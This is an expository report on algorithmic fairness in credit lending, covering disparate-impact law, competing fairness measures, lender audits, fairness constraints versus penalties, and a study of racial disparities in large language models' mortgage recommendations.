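Disparate impact is harder to encode as a number because none of these laws sets a maximum lawful approval gap. An automated system given such a limit might meet it by using the variables that best reveal group membership, and the lender could be accused of using proxies on purpose. A required procedure fits the doctrine better. Before launch, the lender tests the model and its refusal rules for disparities, records why it needs each input that widens a gap, and adopts any alternative that narrows the gap at little or no cost. For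 home loans, and in states whose law covers disparate impact, this prepares the lender for claims it could face today. A company that makes only car loans in a state without such a law has less legal reason to do this, although a change in the federal rule could expose its future loans to such claims.

Testing is legally risky because the results could become evidence against the lender. Regulation B makes some self-tests privileged, but not statistics that a lender derives from its existing loan files. A lender that finds a large disparity and does nothing may be in a worse position than one that never tested. But not testing is also risky, since Massachusetts treated Earnest's alleged failure to test as part of the company's offence.

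The lender also needs to keep its evidence for as long as an applicant can sue. Regulation B generally requires it to keep consumer applications for only 25 months, less than half that time. If the lender deletes the inputs, the model version and the test results after 25 months, it could face a claim in the fourth year and be unable to show why the model refused the applicant.

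## Measuring unfairness between groups

The lender in the invented example approves 80% of group A and 60% of group B. Whether this is unfair depends partly on whether the comparison covers all applicants, only those who would repay, or only those who received a loan. Researchers disagree about which comparison matters, and the same lender can look biased against group B on one measure and in favour of it on another.

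### The main measures

The simplest measure is the adverse impact ratio, the approval rate of the protected group divided by that of the comparison group. In the example it is 60% divided by 80%, or 0.75. Under a rule of thumb from US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign, although fair-lending law sets no such limit.

The ratio depends heavily on the cutoff. It would fall to 0.5 if the lender approved only its safest applicants, and it would be 1 if the lender approved everyone. The ratio can also be high when refusal rates differ greatly. A lender that approves 98% of one group and 96% of another has a ratio of 0.98, but it refuses applicants from the second group twice as often.

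A more serious weakness is that the ratio doesn't account for risk. If a larger share of one group would default, even a lender that never made a mistake would approve a smaller share of that group. Equal approval rates don't guarantee good decisions either. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) points out that a lender could equalize the rates by approving qualified applicants in one group and unqualified ones in the other. This could easily happen by accident if the lender had little data on one group.

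Hardt and colleagues proposed two alternatives. Equal opportunity requires that people who would repay have the same chance of approval in each group. In the example, the lender approves 74 of the 89 applicants in group A who would repay (83%) and 54 of the 84 in group B (64%), so it fails this condition. Equalised odds also requires that people who would default have the same chance of approval in each group. The lender approves 6 of the 11 future defaulters in group A (55%) and 6 of the 16 in group B (38%), so it fails this condition too.

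Calibration is a property of the scores rather than the lending decisions. The scores in the example are calibrated because, in both groups, 15% of the people with a predicted default risk of 15% do default. Becker's profit test compares what the lender earns on loans to each group.

| Measure | Group A | Group B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Approval rate | 80% | 60% |
| Approval rate among people who would repay | 83% | 64% |
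| Approval rate among people who would default | 55% | 38% |
| Default rate among people with a 15% score | 15% | 15% |
| Default rate among approved applicants | 7.5% | 10% |
| Default rate among refused applicants | 25% | 25% |
| Average profit per loan | 55 | 40 |

Because of selective labels, a real lender could not fill in the whole table. If it assumed nothing about refused applicants, the approval rate among good applicants could be anywhere from 79% to 100% in group A and from 57% to 100% in group B. These ranges overlap, so the lender could not tell from its own records which group's good applicants it approved at a higher rate. It could fill the gap with its model's estimates, but only by assuming that the model is accurate for refused applicants in both groups.

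### One cutoff, different averages

Among approved applicants, 7.5% default in group A and 10% in group B, although the lender applies one cutoff to accurate scores. As with the average profits, the rates differ because a larger share of the approved applicants in group B have a 15% risk. It would therefore be a mistake to infer that the lender is more lenient towards group B from the default rates alone, or towards group A from the approval rates alone. Coots and colleagues call this the problem of inframarginality.

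The lender in the example charges everyone the same price, but comparing average profits is more informative when prices follow risk. Suppose the lender sets its prices so that every loan has an expected profit of 40. A repaid loan must earn about 68 if the borrower has a 5% risk of default and about 135 if the risk is 15%. The same people would default, so the default rates would still be 7.5% and 10%, but the average profit would be 40 in both groups.

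If a lender prices by risk, a profit gap between groups suggests that it has misjudged some borrowers' risk or charged some of them more for another reason. The gap could also arise because the lender deliberately demands a higher return on riskier loans, so an auditor has to check for that.

### Why the measures conflict

A lender might hope to satisfy all of these measures by building a better model. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that this is usually impossible. In lending terms, they considered three conditions:

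- the scores are calibrated in each group;
- people who would repay have the same average score in each group;
- people who would default have the same average score in each group.

Scores can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal default rates or the model predicts perfectly. In the example, the scores are accurate, but the average risk score of people who would repay is 10.3% in group A and 15.2% in group B.

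The example's numbers are enough to show how the proof works. With calibrated scores, the scores in each group add up to the number of people who default, which is 11 in group A and 16 in group B. Now suppose that people who would repay have the same average score, x, in both groups, and that people who would default have the same average score, y. Adding up the scores gives

89x + 11y = 11 for group A, and

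84x + 16y = 16 for group B.

The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, so the model would have to assign a risk of 0% to everyone who will repay and 100% to everyone who will default. If both groups had the same default rate, the two equations would be identical and have many solutions.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, reached a similar result for yes-or-no decisions. Let d be a group's default rate, v the default rate among its refused applicants, and s the share of its defaulters that the lender refuses. Then the share of good applicants the lender refuses is

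d/(1 − d) × (1 − v)/v × s.

In the example, v is 25% in both groups. If the lender also refused the same share of defaulters in each group, it would refuse good applicants about 1.5 times as often in group B as in group A, because d is 16% in group B and 11% in group A. The lender actually refuses 36% of good applicants in group B and 17% in group A. This gap is larger because the lender also refuses a larger share of group B's defaulters.

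Chouldechova studied COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. ProPublica journalists had found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be rated high risk. The tool's defenders replied that a high-risk rating meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both claims were correct. Because 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants in the data reoffended, a tool whose high-risk rating meant the same chance of reoffending for both groups could not also have equal error rates.

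The conflict arises with any type of model and with human judgement. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that scores can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the groups' default rates are nearly equal or the predictions are nearly perfect. They do not recommend any of the conditions over the others.

Some pairs of measures are compatible. A lender can keep calibrated scores and still achieve equal opportunity by setting a separate cutoff for each group, although that would be disparate treatment. Better data can also narrow several gaps at once. With the rent records described earlier, the lender would approve 80 people in group B, and the adverse impact ratio would rise to 1. It would approve 86% of good applicants in group B and 83% in group A. Among future defaulters, it would approve 50% in group B and 55% in group A. The default rate among approved applicants would still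 differ, at 10% in group B and 7.5% in group A.

### What the measures cost in 2003 data

Hardt and colleagues estimated how much profit a lender would lose by meeting different fairness conditions. They used 301,536 credit scores from 2003, along with each person's race, recorded as Asian, Black, Hispanic or non-Hispanic white. A person counted as a defaulter if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account over the next 18 to 24 months. Because any account counted, the data included outcomes for people whom a particular lender might have refused.

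The hypothetical lender broke even at a default risk of 18%, which corresponded to a score of 620, a common cutoff for prime loans at the time. The chance of default on a new loan was about 2% at that score, but the team counted defaults on any account because the higher rate made the differences between the conditions clearer.

| Policy | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---:|
| Most profitable cutoff for each racial group | 100% |
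| One cutoff for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | 80.2% |
| Equal approval rates | 69.8% |

Using the same cutoff for every group cost the lender almost nothing, but among people who would not default, it approved a far smaller share of Black people than of white or Asian people. Removing that difference, a standard called equal opportunity, cost the lender less than a quarter as much as equalizing overall approval rates.

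Equalised odds was expensive for the lender because the scores predicted default less well for minority groups. To make mistakes at the same rate in every group, the lender had to give up its better predictions for white people. It also had to set two cutoffs for each group and lend at random, with a set probability, to people who scored between them.

These are historical figures for an imagined lender, not estimates of what a bank would lose today. The results also depend on the break-even point and on how well the scores predict default in each group. Under every policy except the common cutoff, the lender would set cutoffs by race, which US law forbids.

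Hardt and colleagues argue that equal opportunity gives lenders an incentive to improve their predictions. If a lender's predictions are poor for one group, it has to approve more risky applicants in that group to reach enough of the good ones. The lender bears the cost of its poor predictions and can reduce it by collecting better data. But the incentive may not always work this way. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (Fang, Chen and Ansell, 2026) cites research finding that requiring equal outcomes can make companies invest less in accuracy and leave everyone worse off, including the protected group.

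Hardt and colleagues also describe two imaginary populations that cannot be distinguished by any test that uses only people's groups, scores and outcomes. In one, the most accurate score combines people's financial records with something that reveals their group, such as the language they speak at home. In the other, the most accurate score is wealth, which determines who can repay but is unequal between the groups. Scoring people by their language looks like profiling, while scoring them by wealth may not, yet the statistics are identical in both populations. The team therefore recommends using its measures to find possible problems, not to prove that a lender is fair or unfair.

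### Estimating race from names and addresses

All of these measures require knowing each applicant's group. Lenders that are not allowed to ask about race often estimate it with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines the racial make-up of people who share the applicant's surname and of people who live near the applicant. The CFPB and the US Justice Department have used it.

Suppose groups A and B are equally large in the population, and group B makes up 60% of people with an applicant's surname and 80% of people in the applicant's neighbourhood. The surname alone gives odds of 1.5 to 1 that the applicant belongs to group B, and the neighbourhood alone gives odds of 4 to 1. If surname and neighbourhood are unrelated within each group, the combined odds are 6 to 1, a probability of 86%. An auditor can then count the applicant as 86% of a member of group B or label them as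 group B.

Both methods can make a disparity look smaller than it is. In the earlier example of a divided town, 80 applicants from group B and 20 from group A live in the east, and the numbers are reversed in the west. Suppose an auditor knows only where people live. The lender approves 64% of easterners and 76% of westerners.

| How the auditor assigns groups | Adverse impact ratio |
|---|---:|
| Uses applicants' true groups | 0.75 |
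| Labels every easterner B and every westerner A | 0.84 |
| Counts each easterner as 80% B and each westerner as 20% B | 0.90 |

The auditor gets a ratio above 0.8 with either method, because each estimated group contains people from both real groups. Labelling people by address would instead exaggerate the disparity if a lender treated all easterners worse regardless of their group.

### The audit of an online lender

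Coots and colleagues had access to all the variables that a large US online platform used to assess its applicants, which is rare for outside researchers. The platform approves and prices unsecured personal loans without human involvement, and its model does not use race or gender. The main analysis covers 79,251 three-year loans from 2019, averaging about $9,400.

The audit measured profit by the annualised internal rate of return, the yearly rate at which the value of the repayments equals the amount lent. The platform estimated borrowers' race using BISG and their gender from first names.

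| Borrowers | Average interest rate | Default rate | Lender's annual return |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| White | 19.4% | 10.7% | 8.3–8.8% |
| Hispanic | 20.3% | 12.4% | 8.3–8.8% |
| Asian | 19.1% | 10.6% | 8.3–8.8% |
| Black | 20.2% | 13.4% | 7.7% |
| Women | 19.6% | 10.5% | 9.1% |
| Men | 19.7% | 11.8% | 8.3% |

Black borrowers paid an average of 0.8 percentage points more interest than white borrowers, but this did not cover the extra losses on their loans. Women and men paid almost the same rate, even though women defaulted less often. Judged by profit, the rates were relatively favourable to Black borrowers and men, whereas a comparison of interest rates alone would suggest that the platform treated Black borrowers worse.

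The team considered whether the lender had intended this. The lender aims for higher returns on riskier loans, and Black and male borrowers were among those from whom it sought the highest returns, so its pricing policy should have produced the opposite pattern. The team also considered whether Black borrowers and men were better at shopping around and accepted only good offers. To test this, it used a second data set of 125,345 applications from 2021 to 2023 to estimate the returns if every approved applicant had accepted the loan they first requested. The differences between groups remained.

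The most likely explanation is that the lender's model misjudged risk. The platform withheld its risk scores, so Coots and colleagues built their own XGBoost model from the same variables. Their model noticeably underestimated the risk of Black borrowers and slightly overestimated that of women. It was well calibrated for men and for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. The platform's interest rates suggest the same errors, since at any given rate Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women defaulted less often than men.

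Adding race and gender to the rebuilt model corrected these errors. The AUC barely changed, rising from 0.665 to 0.667, so a lender that checked only how well its model ranked borrowers would probably have missed the problem. But the correction changed who would get a loan and at what price:

| Applicants | Change in approval rate | Change in average interest rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Black | −3 points | +0.8 points |
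| White, Hispanic and Asian | About +1 point | Almost none |
| Men | −0.5 points | +0.3 points |
| Women | +1.5 points | Almost none |

Coots and colleagues see a conflict between ignoring race and gender, as US law requires, and charging similar prices to people with similar risks. Calibrating risk estimates by race and gender would help women but make credit scarcer and more expensive for Black applicants, which would widen some of the gaps that an adverse impact ratio measures.

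Nobody knows exactly why the model misjudged these groups, but Coots and colleagues suggest that people with the same recorded finances may differ in how much help they can get from family and friends when money is short. A lender could look for lawful data that measures this difference, but it is unclear what that data would be. The model's errors are compatible with Blattner and Nelson's evidence that credit scores are less precise for minority applicants, because a model can underestimate a group's average risk and still overestimate the risk of many people in it.

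The audit has several limits, most of which its authors acknowledge. It tests prices, not approvals, so the profit test would not detect it if the lender refused some minority applicants at random and gave the rest fair terms. Race and gender were estimated, which may hide part of the true disparities, and the estimates were missing for 15% and 17% of borrowers respectively. The results come from one lender, although other studies have found that consumer credit scores underestimate the risk of Black borrowers and overestimate that of women. The loans also ran through the pandemic, which may have affected repayment differently in each group.

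### Whether meeting a measure helps the group

A lender can close a gap without helping anyone in the disadvantaged group. The lender in the example could equalise the approval rates by refusing the 20 people in group A who have a 15% risk. This would cost 200, compared with 1,000 for approving 20 more people in group B. The lender would then approve 60 people in each group, and its approval rates for good applicants would also be almost equal, at about 64%.

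The cheapest response depends on the size of the groups. If group B had only ten members, with the same mix of risks, approving two more would cost 100, so the lender would prefer to lend more to group B. Whether this helps the group depends on how the loans turn out for the borrowers.

*Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) uses a simple model to study how loan approvals affect a group's average credit score. In the model, repaying a loan raises a borrower's score, defaulting lowers it, and refused applicants' scores stay the same on average. As a lender approves more of a group, the group's average score initially rises because the lender starts with the safest applicants. Eventually the additional borrowers are so risky that the average starts to fall.

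Suppose a repaid loan adds 20 points to a borrower's score and a default takes away 80. A loan to someone with a 25% risk then changes their score by

0.75 × 20 − 0.25 × 80 = −5 points

on average. Under the original policy, the average score in group B rises by 6 points. If the lender approves 20 more people, it rises by only 5. Liu and colleagues call this relative harm, because the group does worse than it would if the lender simply maximised profit. Active harm means that the group's average score actually falls. If a default took away only 40 points, each extra loan would raise the borrower's score by an average of 5 points, and the same policy would help.

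Liu and colleagues proved that both equal approval rates and equal opportunity can raise a group's average score, lower it or leave it unchanged. Equal approval rates are more likely to do harm when the disadvantaged group is small, because the lender then loses little profit by making many risky loans to that group to meet the condition. Equal opportunity can also reduce lending to the disadvantaged group if a profit-maximising lender would otherwise approve a smaller share of that group than of the other group, but a larger share of its good borrowers.

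In the model, a lender that maximises profit never lowers a group's average score, provided that loans need a lower default risk to be profitable than to improve borrowers' scores. Liu and colleagues consider this assumption realistic because the lender can lose the whole loan but earns only the interest. It is less convincing for very expensive loans, which can be profitable even when many borrowers default.

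Fairness conditions are more likely to help if the lender has overestimated a group's risk, because some of the extra loans then go to people it should have approved anyway. If the lender has underestimated the risk, as the platform in the audit apparently did for Black borrowers, the extra loans are more likely to default. So a lender cannot tell from its approval rates alone whether closing the gap between groups would help.

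Credit scores are also just one of the things that matter to borrowers. A loan that helps someone get a job may leave them better off even if their score falls. Liu and colleagues note that the model can include the harm of being refused a loan, and that many of their results hold for other measures of well-being. But lenders would need to know how loans and refusals affect people's lives, and they rarely collect that information.

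### How hard it is to qualify next time

Fang and colleagues propose comparing how much refused applicants in each group would have to change to qualify. Two similar applicants may both be refused, even though one needs to earn $200 more to qualify and the other $400 more. They measure effort as the smallest set of feasible changes that would lead to approval, weighted by how difficult each change is. They treat some characteristics, such as the purpose of the loan, as impossible to change. They then compare the average effort of refused applicants in each group.

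The study tested this on US mortgages from 2018, using 9,195 borrowers with a recorded gender. Women and men had similar credit scores and almost identical repayment rates, about 93%. But among borrowers the model would have refused, women needed more effort than men to qualify, even when the model approved both groups at nearly the same rate. Women's lower average income may be part of the reason, although they also had smaller loans and borrowed a smaller share of the property's value, which should have made it easier for them to qualify.

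The evidence for this gap is weak. Fang and colleagues measured the distance between the two distributions of effort on a scale from 0 to 1. It averaged 0.125 over five runs, with a standard deviation of 0.093, so the gap varied greatly from run to run. The data also covered only people who had received a mortgage, so the "refused" applicants were borrowers whom the study's model would have rejected. Real refused applicants may be different.

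Penalizing unequal effort during training reduced the gap by more than half, with little loss of accuracy and a modest fall in risk-adjusted profit. Another version accounted for how one change can cause others, such as a higher income reducing the ratio of debt to income. It reduced the gap by more than 90%, but accuracy fell more and credit losses rose.

A lender can do well on this measure and still refuse many more people in one group. In the invented example, everyone the lender refuses has a 25% risk of default and would need to get below 16.7%. If that is equally difficult in both groups, effort is equal, even though the lender refuses 40 people in group B and 20 in group A. The average can also improve without qualifying becoming easier for anyone. If a lender starts refusing women who used to qualify narrowly, the average effort among refused women falls. Fang and colleagues think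 their method may have made the model stricter with borderline applicants, which would explain why it approved fewer loans.

The result also depends on how the lender weighs different kinds of change. Under one plan, an applicant earning $92,000 would have to earn about $25,000 more, raise their credit score by 13 points, slightly reduce their debts and the loan amount, and find a co-borrower. How hard that is depends on the person's job and family, which the data do not cover. Fang and colleagues accept that unequal effort alone does not prove unfairness, since one group's refused applicants may really be riskier. They have not tested whether people can follow such plans, or whether those who follow them later get a loan.

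## Combining the objectives in one system

To weigh profit against disparity, a lender has to build both into its software. The break-even rule already covers the money earned and lost on loans, including the cost of false declines. The lender can add its other objectives by setting limits, applying penalties, changing the training data, or correcting the model's decisions.

### Five ways to write the aims down

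Let a and b be the percentages of groups A and B that the lender approves. A fairness constraint sets a limit that the system must respect:

maximise profit, subject to b/a ≥ r.

If r is 0.8, the system looks for the most profitable policy among those with an adverse impact ratio of at least 0.8. A penalty puts a price on the disparity instead:

maximise profit − w × |a − b|.

The penalty weight w is the profit the lender will give up to narrow the approval gap by one percentage point. The lender can subtract further penalties for other harms, such as complaints, each with its own weight.

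A lender can also change the training data. Reweighing, one of eight methods that Kozodoi and colleagues compared in their 2021 preprint on fairness in credit scoring, gives each past borrower the weight

(number expected if group and repayment were unrelated) / (number observed).

Suppose the lender in the invented example had repayment records for all 200 applicants. Of these, 173 repaid, so group B would contain 86.5 of the repayers if group and repayment were unrelated. It contains 84, so each of them gets a weight of 1.03, while each of the group's 16 defaulters gets a weight of 0.84. After weighting, both groups have a default rate of 13.5%. But the method has no target for approvals, so the lender learns the approval gap only after retraining. In this case the gap stays the same, because a model that uses only the three risk bands would now estimate default risk at 14.9% for the middle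 band and 24.3% for the riskiest, and the lender would approve the same people as before.

Reject option classification changes a model's decisions without changing the model. Among the applicants closest to the cutoff, where the decision is least certain, it approves those from the disadvantaged group and refuses the rest. If the lender applies it to everyone within two percentage points of the 16.7% cutoff, the lender refuses the 20 people in group A with a 15% risk and approves 60 people in each group. If the lender widens the band to nine points either side, it approves all 100 people in group B and still 60 in group A. No band width produces an intermediate gap in approval rates, such as 10 points.

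Finally, an override rule, such as refusing anyone with a recent bankruptcy, takes precedence over the model, so the lender has to measure disparity after such rules are applied. If a constrained model approves 75 people in group A and 60 in group B, the ratio of B's approvals to A's is 0.8. If the bankruptcy rule then removes three people from group A and six from group B, the ratio falls to 0.75.

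| Approach | Number to choose | Who has to choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness constraint | The limit r | Senior managers with legal advice, because it fixes how much disparity the lender accepts |
| Penalty | The weight w | Senior managers, because it fixes how much profit a smaller gap is worth |
| Reweighing | How fully to apply the weights | Developers, who then report the resulting gap to managers |
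| Changed decisions | The width of the band | Managers and lawyers, because the rule treats the groups differently |
| Override rule | The trigger, and when the rule runs | The committee that sets credit policy |

*The Fair Lending Model* (2026), which draws on interviews with practitioners, found that in practice lenders nearly always set such thresholds ad hoc. Staff responsible for model performance and staff responsible for fair lending had to "hash it out".

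US law restricts several of these approaches. Reject option classification is disparate treatment, and so is any constraint or penalty that leads the system to set a separate cutoff for each group. The calculations below still allow group-specific decisions, to show what an optimiser does without this legal restriction.

### Meeting a target by refusing more people

Suppose the lender's managers require a ratio of at least 0.8. The lender currently approves 80 people in group A and 60 in group B. It could approve four more people in group B, all with a 25% risk, at a cost of 50 each, or 200 in total. Or it could refuse five people in group A with a 15% risk, each worth 10, at a total cost of 50. Both policies meet the target, since 64/80 and 60/75 equal 0.8.

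An optimiser takes the cheaper option, which is to refuse five people the lender would otherwise have approved. About four of them would have repaid, and nobody in group B gets an extra loan. Philosophers call this levelling down, which means reducing inequality by making some people worse off and nobody better off.

A penalty produces the same kind of result. Narrowing the approval gap by one percentage point costs 10 if the lender refuses one more person in group A, or 50 if it approves one more in group B. If the penalty weight is below 10, the optimiser leaves the gap unchanged. Above 10, it closes the whole gap by refusing all 20 people in group A with a 15% default risk, 17 of whom would have repaid. Raising the weight to 20 or 200 has no further effect.

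Managers can rule this out by adding a second constraint that requires group A's approval rate to be at least 80%. Reaching a ratio of 0.8 then costs 200, and closing the gap completely costs 1,000. Under this constraint, a penalty has no effect until its weight exceeds 50.

| Policy | Approved in A | Approved in B | Approval gap | Expected profit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Break-even rule | 80 | 60 | 20 | 6,800 |
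| Ratio of at least 0.8 | 75 | 60 | 15 | 6,750 |
| Ratio of at least 0.8, with the floor | 80 | 64 | 16 | 6,600 |
| Penalty weight above 10 | 60 | 60 | 0 | 6,600 |
| Penalty weight above 50, with the floor | 80 | 80 | 0 | 5,800 |

The example makes the problem look starker than it usually would be, because it has only three levels of risk. With finely graded scores, the lender expects to make or lose almost nothing on applicants just above or below the cutoff, so the first few changes in either direction cost it little. An optimiser would therefore both tighten the cutoff for group A and loosen it for group B. Some people in group B would gain, but part of the improvement in the ratio would still come from new refusals in group A.

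The lender could also replace the gap with a different measure. *Fairness vs Performance* (Wilms and Heitz, 2026) includes measures that depend only on the worst-off group's outcome, give extra weight to disadvantaged groups, or require a minimum for every group. If the objective rewarded raising the lower approval rate, the lender would gain nothing by refusing people in group A. It would have to approve more people in group B, although a loan to someone with a 25% risk of default may not leave that person better off.

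A different measure can harm the group it was meant to protect. If managers required equal default rates among borrowers in the two groups, the cheapest solution would be to refuse 20 of the 30 people in group B with a 15% risk. This would lower group B's default rate from 10% to group A's 7.5%, at a cost of 200, and the lender would approve 40 people in group B compared with 80 in group A.

### The frontier of available trade-offs

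A policy lies on the Pareto frontier if no other policy does better on one aim without doing worse on the other. Without the floor, the frontier in the example runs in a straight line from a gap of 20 points and a profit of 6,800 to no gap and a profit of 6,600. With the floor, it ends at a profit of 5,800 instead.

Wilms and Heitz proved that, for a wide range of fairness measures, the frontier consists of group-specific cutoffs on the probability of repayment, whether the developer changes the data, the training or the final decisions. To find the frontier, a lender needs to know only how risk is distributed within each group and what each outcome is worth. It can then try every pair of cutoffs and discard any that another pair outperforms. Wilms and Heitz tried about four million decision rules this way on an artificial population.

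For some measures, the best cutoff for a group approves its riskier applicants and refuses its safer ones. A lender that finds such a policy on its frontier has good reason to doubt the measure.

The legal restriction on group-specific cutoffs can be expensive. If the lender in the example has to use one cutoff for everyone, it can close the gap by moving that cutoff only if it approves all 200 applicants. That costs 3,000, compared with 200 for the levelling-down policy. A lawful model may therefore be unable to reach the frontier with the same data. Better data, such as the rent records described earlier, would move the frontier itself.

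Removing the protected characteristic from the data doesn't necessarily stop the system from treating the groups differently. In one of Wilms and Heitz's examples, a trained algorithm that did not use the characteristic still arrived at group-specific cutoffs. This can happen when other variables act as proxies for the characteristic.

In the divided town described earlier, 80% of group B lives in the east and 80% of group A in the west. An optimiser without data on group membership, but able to set a separate cutoff for each side of town, could refuse everyone in the west with a 15% risk. This would exclude 16 people in group A and six in group B. The lender would then approve 64 people in group A and 54 in group B, raising the ratio to 0.84. This would cost the lender 220, more than closing the whole gap with group-specific cutoffs. Six people in group B would also lose their loans because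 of a change meant to make lending fairer to their group. A lender that deliberately let its system use address this way could also face a claim of disparate treatment by proxy.

Even a complete frontier does not determine which point on it to choose. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) draws one for a bank that lends to men and women, and acknowledges that its framework offers no principled way to choose the trade-off. The frontier is also an estimate. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) weighed how much each input adds to prediction against how much it reveals about demographic group. For a mortgage-related input, a cautious estimate at the 99% confidence level no longer supported the claim that the gain in prediction outweighed the information revealed about group.

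### Why a penalty can miss a point that a limit reaches

Suppose managers accept an approval gap of up to 10 points. If this limit is set as a constraint, the lender refuses ten people in group A and earns 6,700. If the gap is penalised instead, a penalty weight below 10 leaves it at 20 points and a weight above 10 closes it. At a weight of exactly 10, all the policies in between have the same score, so the optimiser may not pick the one the managers want.

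If the frontier bends inwards, even an exact weight cannot help. Suppose the lender has three finished models to choose from:

| Model | Approval gap | Expected profit |
|---|---:|---:|
| X | 20 | 6,800 |
| Y | 10 | 6,650 |
| Z | 0 | 6,600 |

Model Y beats X only if the penalty weight is above 15, and it beats Z only if the weight is below 5. No weight satisfies both conditions, so a lender that uses a penalty will never select Y, though it would select Y under a constraint that allows a gap of up to 10 points.

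Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give a mathematical example of the same failure. The task is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x below a limit between 0 and 1. The answer is the point where sin x equals the limit. If a developer instead minimises

cos x + c × sin x,

every c below 1 gives x = π/2, which breaks the limit, and every c above 1 gives x = 0, which goes much further than the limit requires. In general, a weighted sum can reach only those points on a trade-off curve that lie on its outer, convex edge. A developer can rarely tell in advance whether the curve bends inwards near the limit, because that requires knowing the solution.

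Even when a suitable weight exists, it is hard to set. There is no obvious starting value, and the right value for one model may be wrong for the next. Ramirez and colleagues give an example in which a developer wants a neural network to use at most half of its parameters and needs seven complete training runs to find an acceptable penalty.

Alternatively, the software can adjust the weight during training, raising it while the system breaks the limit and lowering it when there is room to spare. This is the Lagrangian method, and it can still be unstable. In the lender's example, the weight would stay near 10 while the policy jumped between 80 and 60 approvals in group A. Ramirez and colleagues had to use a damped version to solve their cosine problem. The lender could also minimise the larger of two weighted shortfalls instead of their sum, as *Double Fairness Policy Learning* (2026) does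 to balance two fairness measures. Model Y falls short of the best profit by 150 and of the best gap by 10 points. If a point counts for 15, Y's larger shortfall is 150, compared with 300 for X and 200 for Z, so this method can select Y.

A constraint also makes the lender's decision easier to see. If managers cap the gap at 10 points, anyone with the results can check whether the system complies. If the lender uses a penalty instead, a developer may regard lowering its weight from 12 to 8 as routine tuning, although in the example this reopens the entire gap.

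Ramirez and colleagues accept that penalties suit aims that are preferences rather than requirements, and that a system that meets a limit in training may break it on new cases. US law sets no maximum approval gap, so a lender could reasonably treat the gap as a preference. A lender that does so should report the gap that the penalty produced and the number of people in each group whose decision changed.

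### What the corrections cost on real loans

Kozodoi and colleagues tested their eight methods on seven loan datasets, ranging from 1,000 to 307,511 records. They compared applicants under 25 with older ones and measured each method against a model with no fairness correction. The error-rate gap in the table combines the differences between the two age groups in how often the lender approves applicants who default and refuses applicants who would repay.

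| Method | How it works | Profit | Approval gap | Error-rate gap |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reweighing | Weights past borrowers | −23% | −66% | −61% |
| Disparate impact remover | Alters inputs so that they reveal less about group | −11% | −5% | −5% |
| Prejudice remover | Adds a penalty during training | −4% | −12% | −9% |
| Adversarial debiasing | Trains against a second model that guesses the group | −14% | −9% | −3% |
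| Meta fair algorithm | Adds a constraint during training | −7% | +7% | +21% |
| Reject option classification | Changes uncertain decisions | −31% | −75% | −75% |
| Equalised odds processor | Adjusts cutoffs to equalise error rates | −60% | −26% | +11% |
| Platt scaling | Recalibrates scores in each group | −27% | +85% | +108% |

The penalty appears to cost little partly because the team chose its weight to maximise profit, which favours a weak penalty. The table therefore doesn't show that penalties are better than constraints at the same level of fairness. The constrained method widened both gaps, perhaps because a limit that holds on past borrowers may not hold on new ones.

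The preprint's best-known result, drawn from its frontiers, is that a lender could bring the error-rate gap below 0.2 while giving up an average of 4.91% of its profit, whereas removing the gap entirely would cost more than 35%. The team concluded that lenders can reduce discrimination to a reasonable level at a relatively low cost.

That conclusion depends on 0.2 being a reasonable level. The lender in the invented example, which approves 80% of one group and 60% of the other, has an error-rate gap of 0.18 before it corrects anything. The estimated cost may also be too low, because each frontier consists of the runs that did best on the test data, but a lender must choose its method before seeing the results. The double counting in the preprint's profit formula distorts the percentages further. A comparison of younger and older borrowers may also be a poor guide to differences by race or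 sex.

In *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, Alcarva (2026) reached a more optimistic conclusion from 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe. The study compared a disadvantaged ethnic and socioeconomic group with other applicants, and none of the models used sensitive characteristics as inputs. Logistic regression had an AUC of 0.734 and an adverse impact ratio of 0.67. A neural network ranked applicants better, with an AUC of 0.792, but had a lower adverse impact ratio of 0.58.

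Reweighing raised the ratio to 0.85 and lowered the AUC by 0.011. Adversarial debiasing raised the ratio to 0.84, and its AUC of 0.765 was still higher than the uncorrected logistic regression's. Alcarva infers that the trade-off between fairness and accuracy is weaker than people assume.

The figures support that claim for accuracy but not for profit. AUC measures the ranking of all applicants, while profit depends on those near the cutoff. Even a small difference in AUC can noticeably change how many people a lender approves, as it did in Zhao and Cochran's simulation. Readers also can't tell from an AUC and a ratio whether the lender approved more people in the disadvantaged group or refused more people outside it. Reweighing did well at narrowing the gap in both studies, but it reduced profit by 23% in the one that measured profit.

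### Objectives given in words

A lender could also give the whole application to a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, and describe the lender's aims in a sentence. This is uncommon, and these models generally predict default from tables of figures less accurately than specialised models do. Researchers have still tested them on loan files, partly because lenders may use them for related tasks such as reading documents.

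Bowen, Stein and colleagues ran the most detailed early test, reported in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (2025). They took 1,000 real US mortgage applications from 2022 and made six versions of each, labelling the applicant Black or white and assigning a credit score of 640, 715 or 790. They then asked OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo whether to approve the loan and what interest rate to offer. The request did not include a profit margin, a cost of default or a limit on disparity.

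The model recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white applicants, a gap equivalent to about 120 credit-score points. Among applicants with low credit scores, the gap was 13.3 percentage points. The model also recommended interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher for Black applicants.

The team put the same questions to seven other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. All eight models recommended higher interest rates for Black applicants, though a few showed no clear gap in approvals. The share of loans they approved ranged from 58% to 100%, so a lender that switched models could have drastically changed its approval cutoff without changing its instructions.

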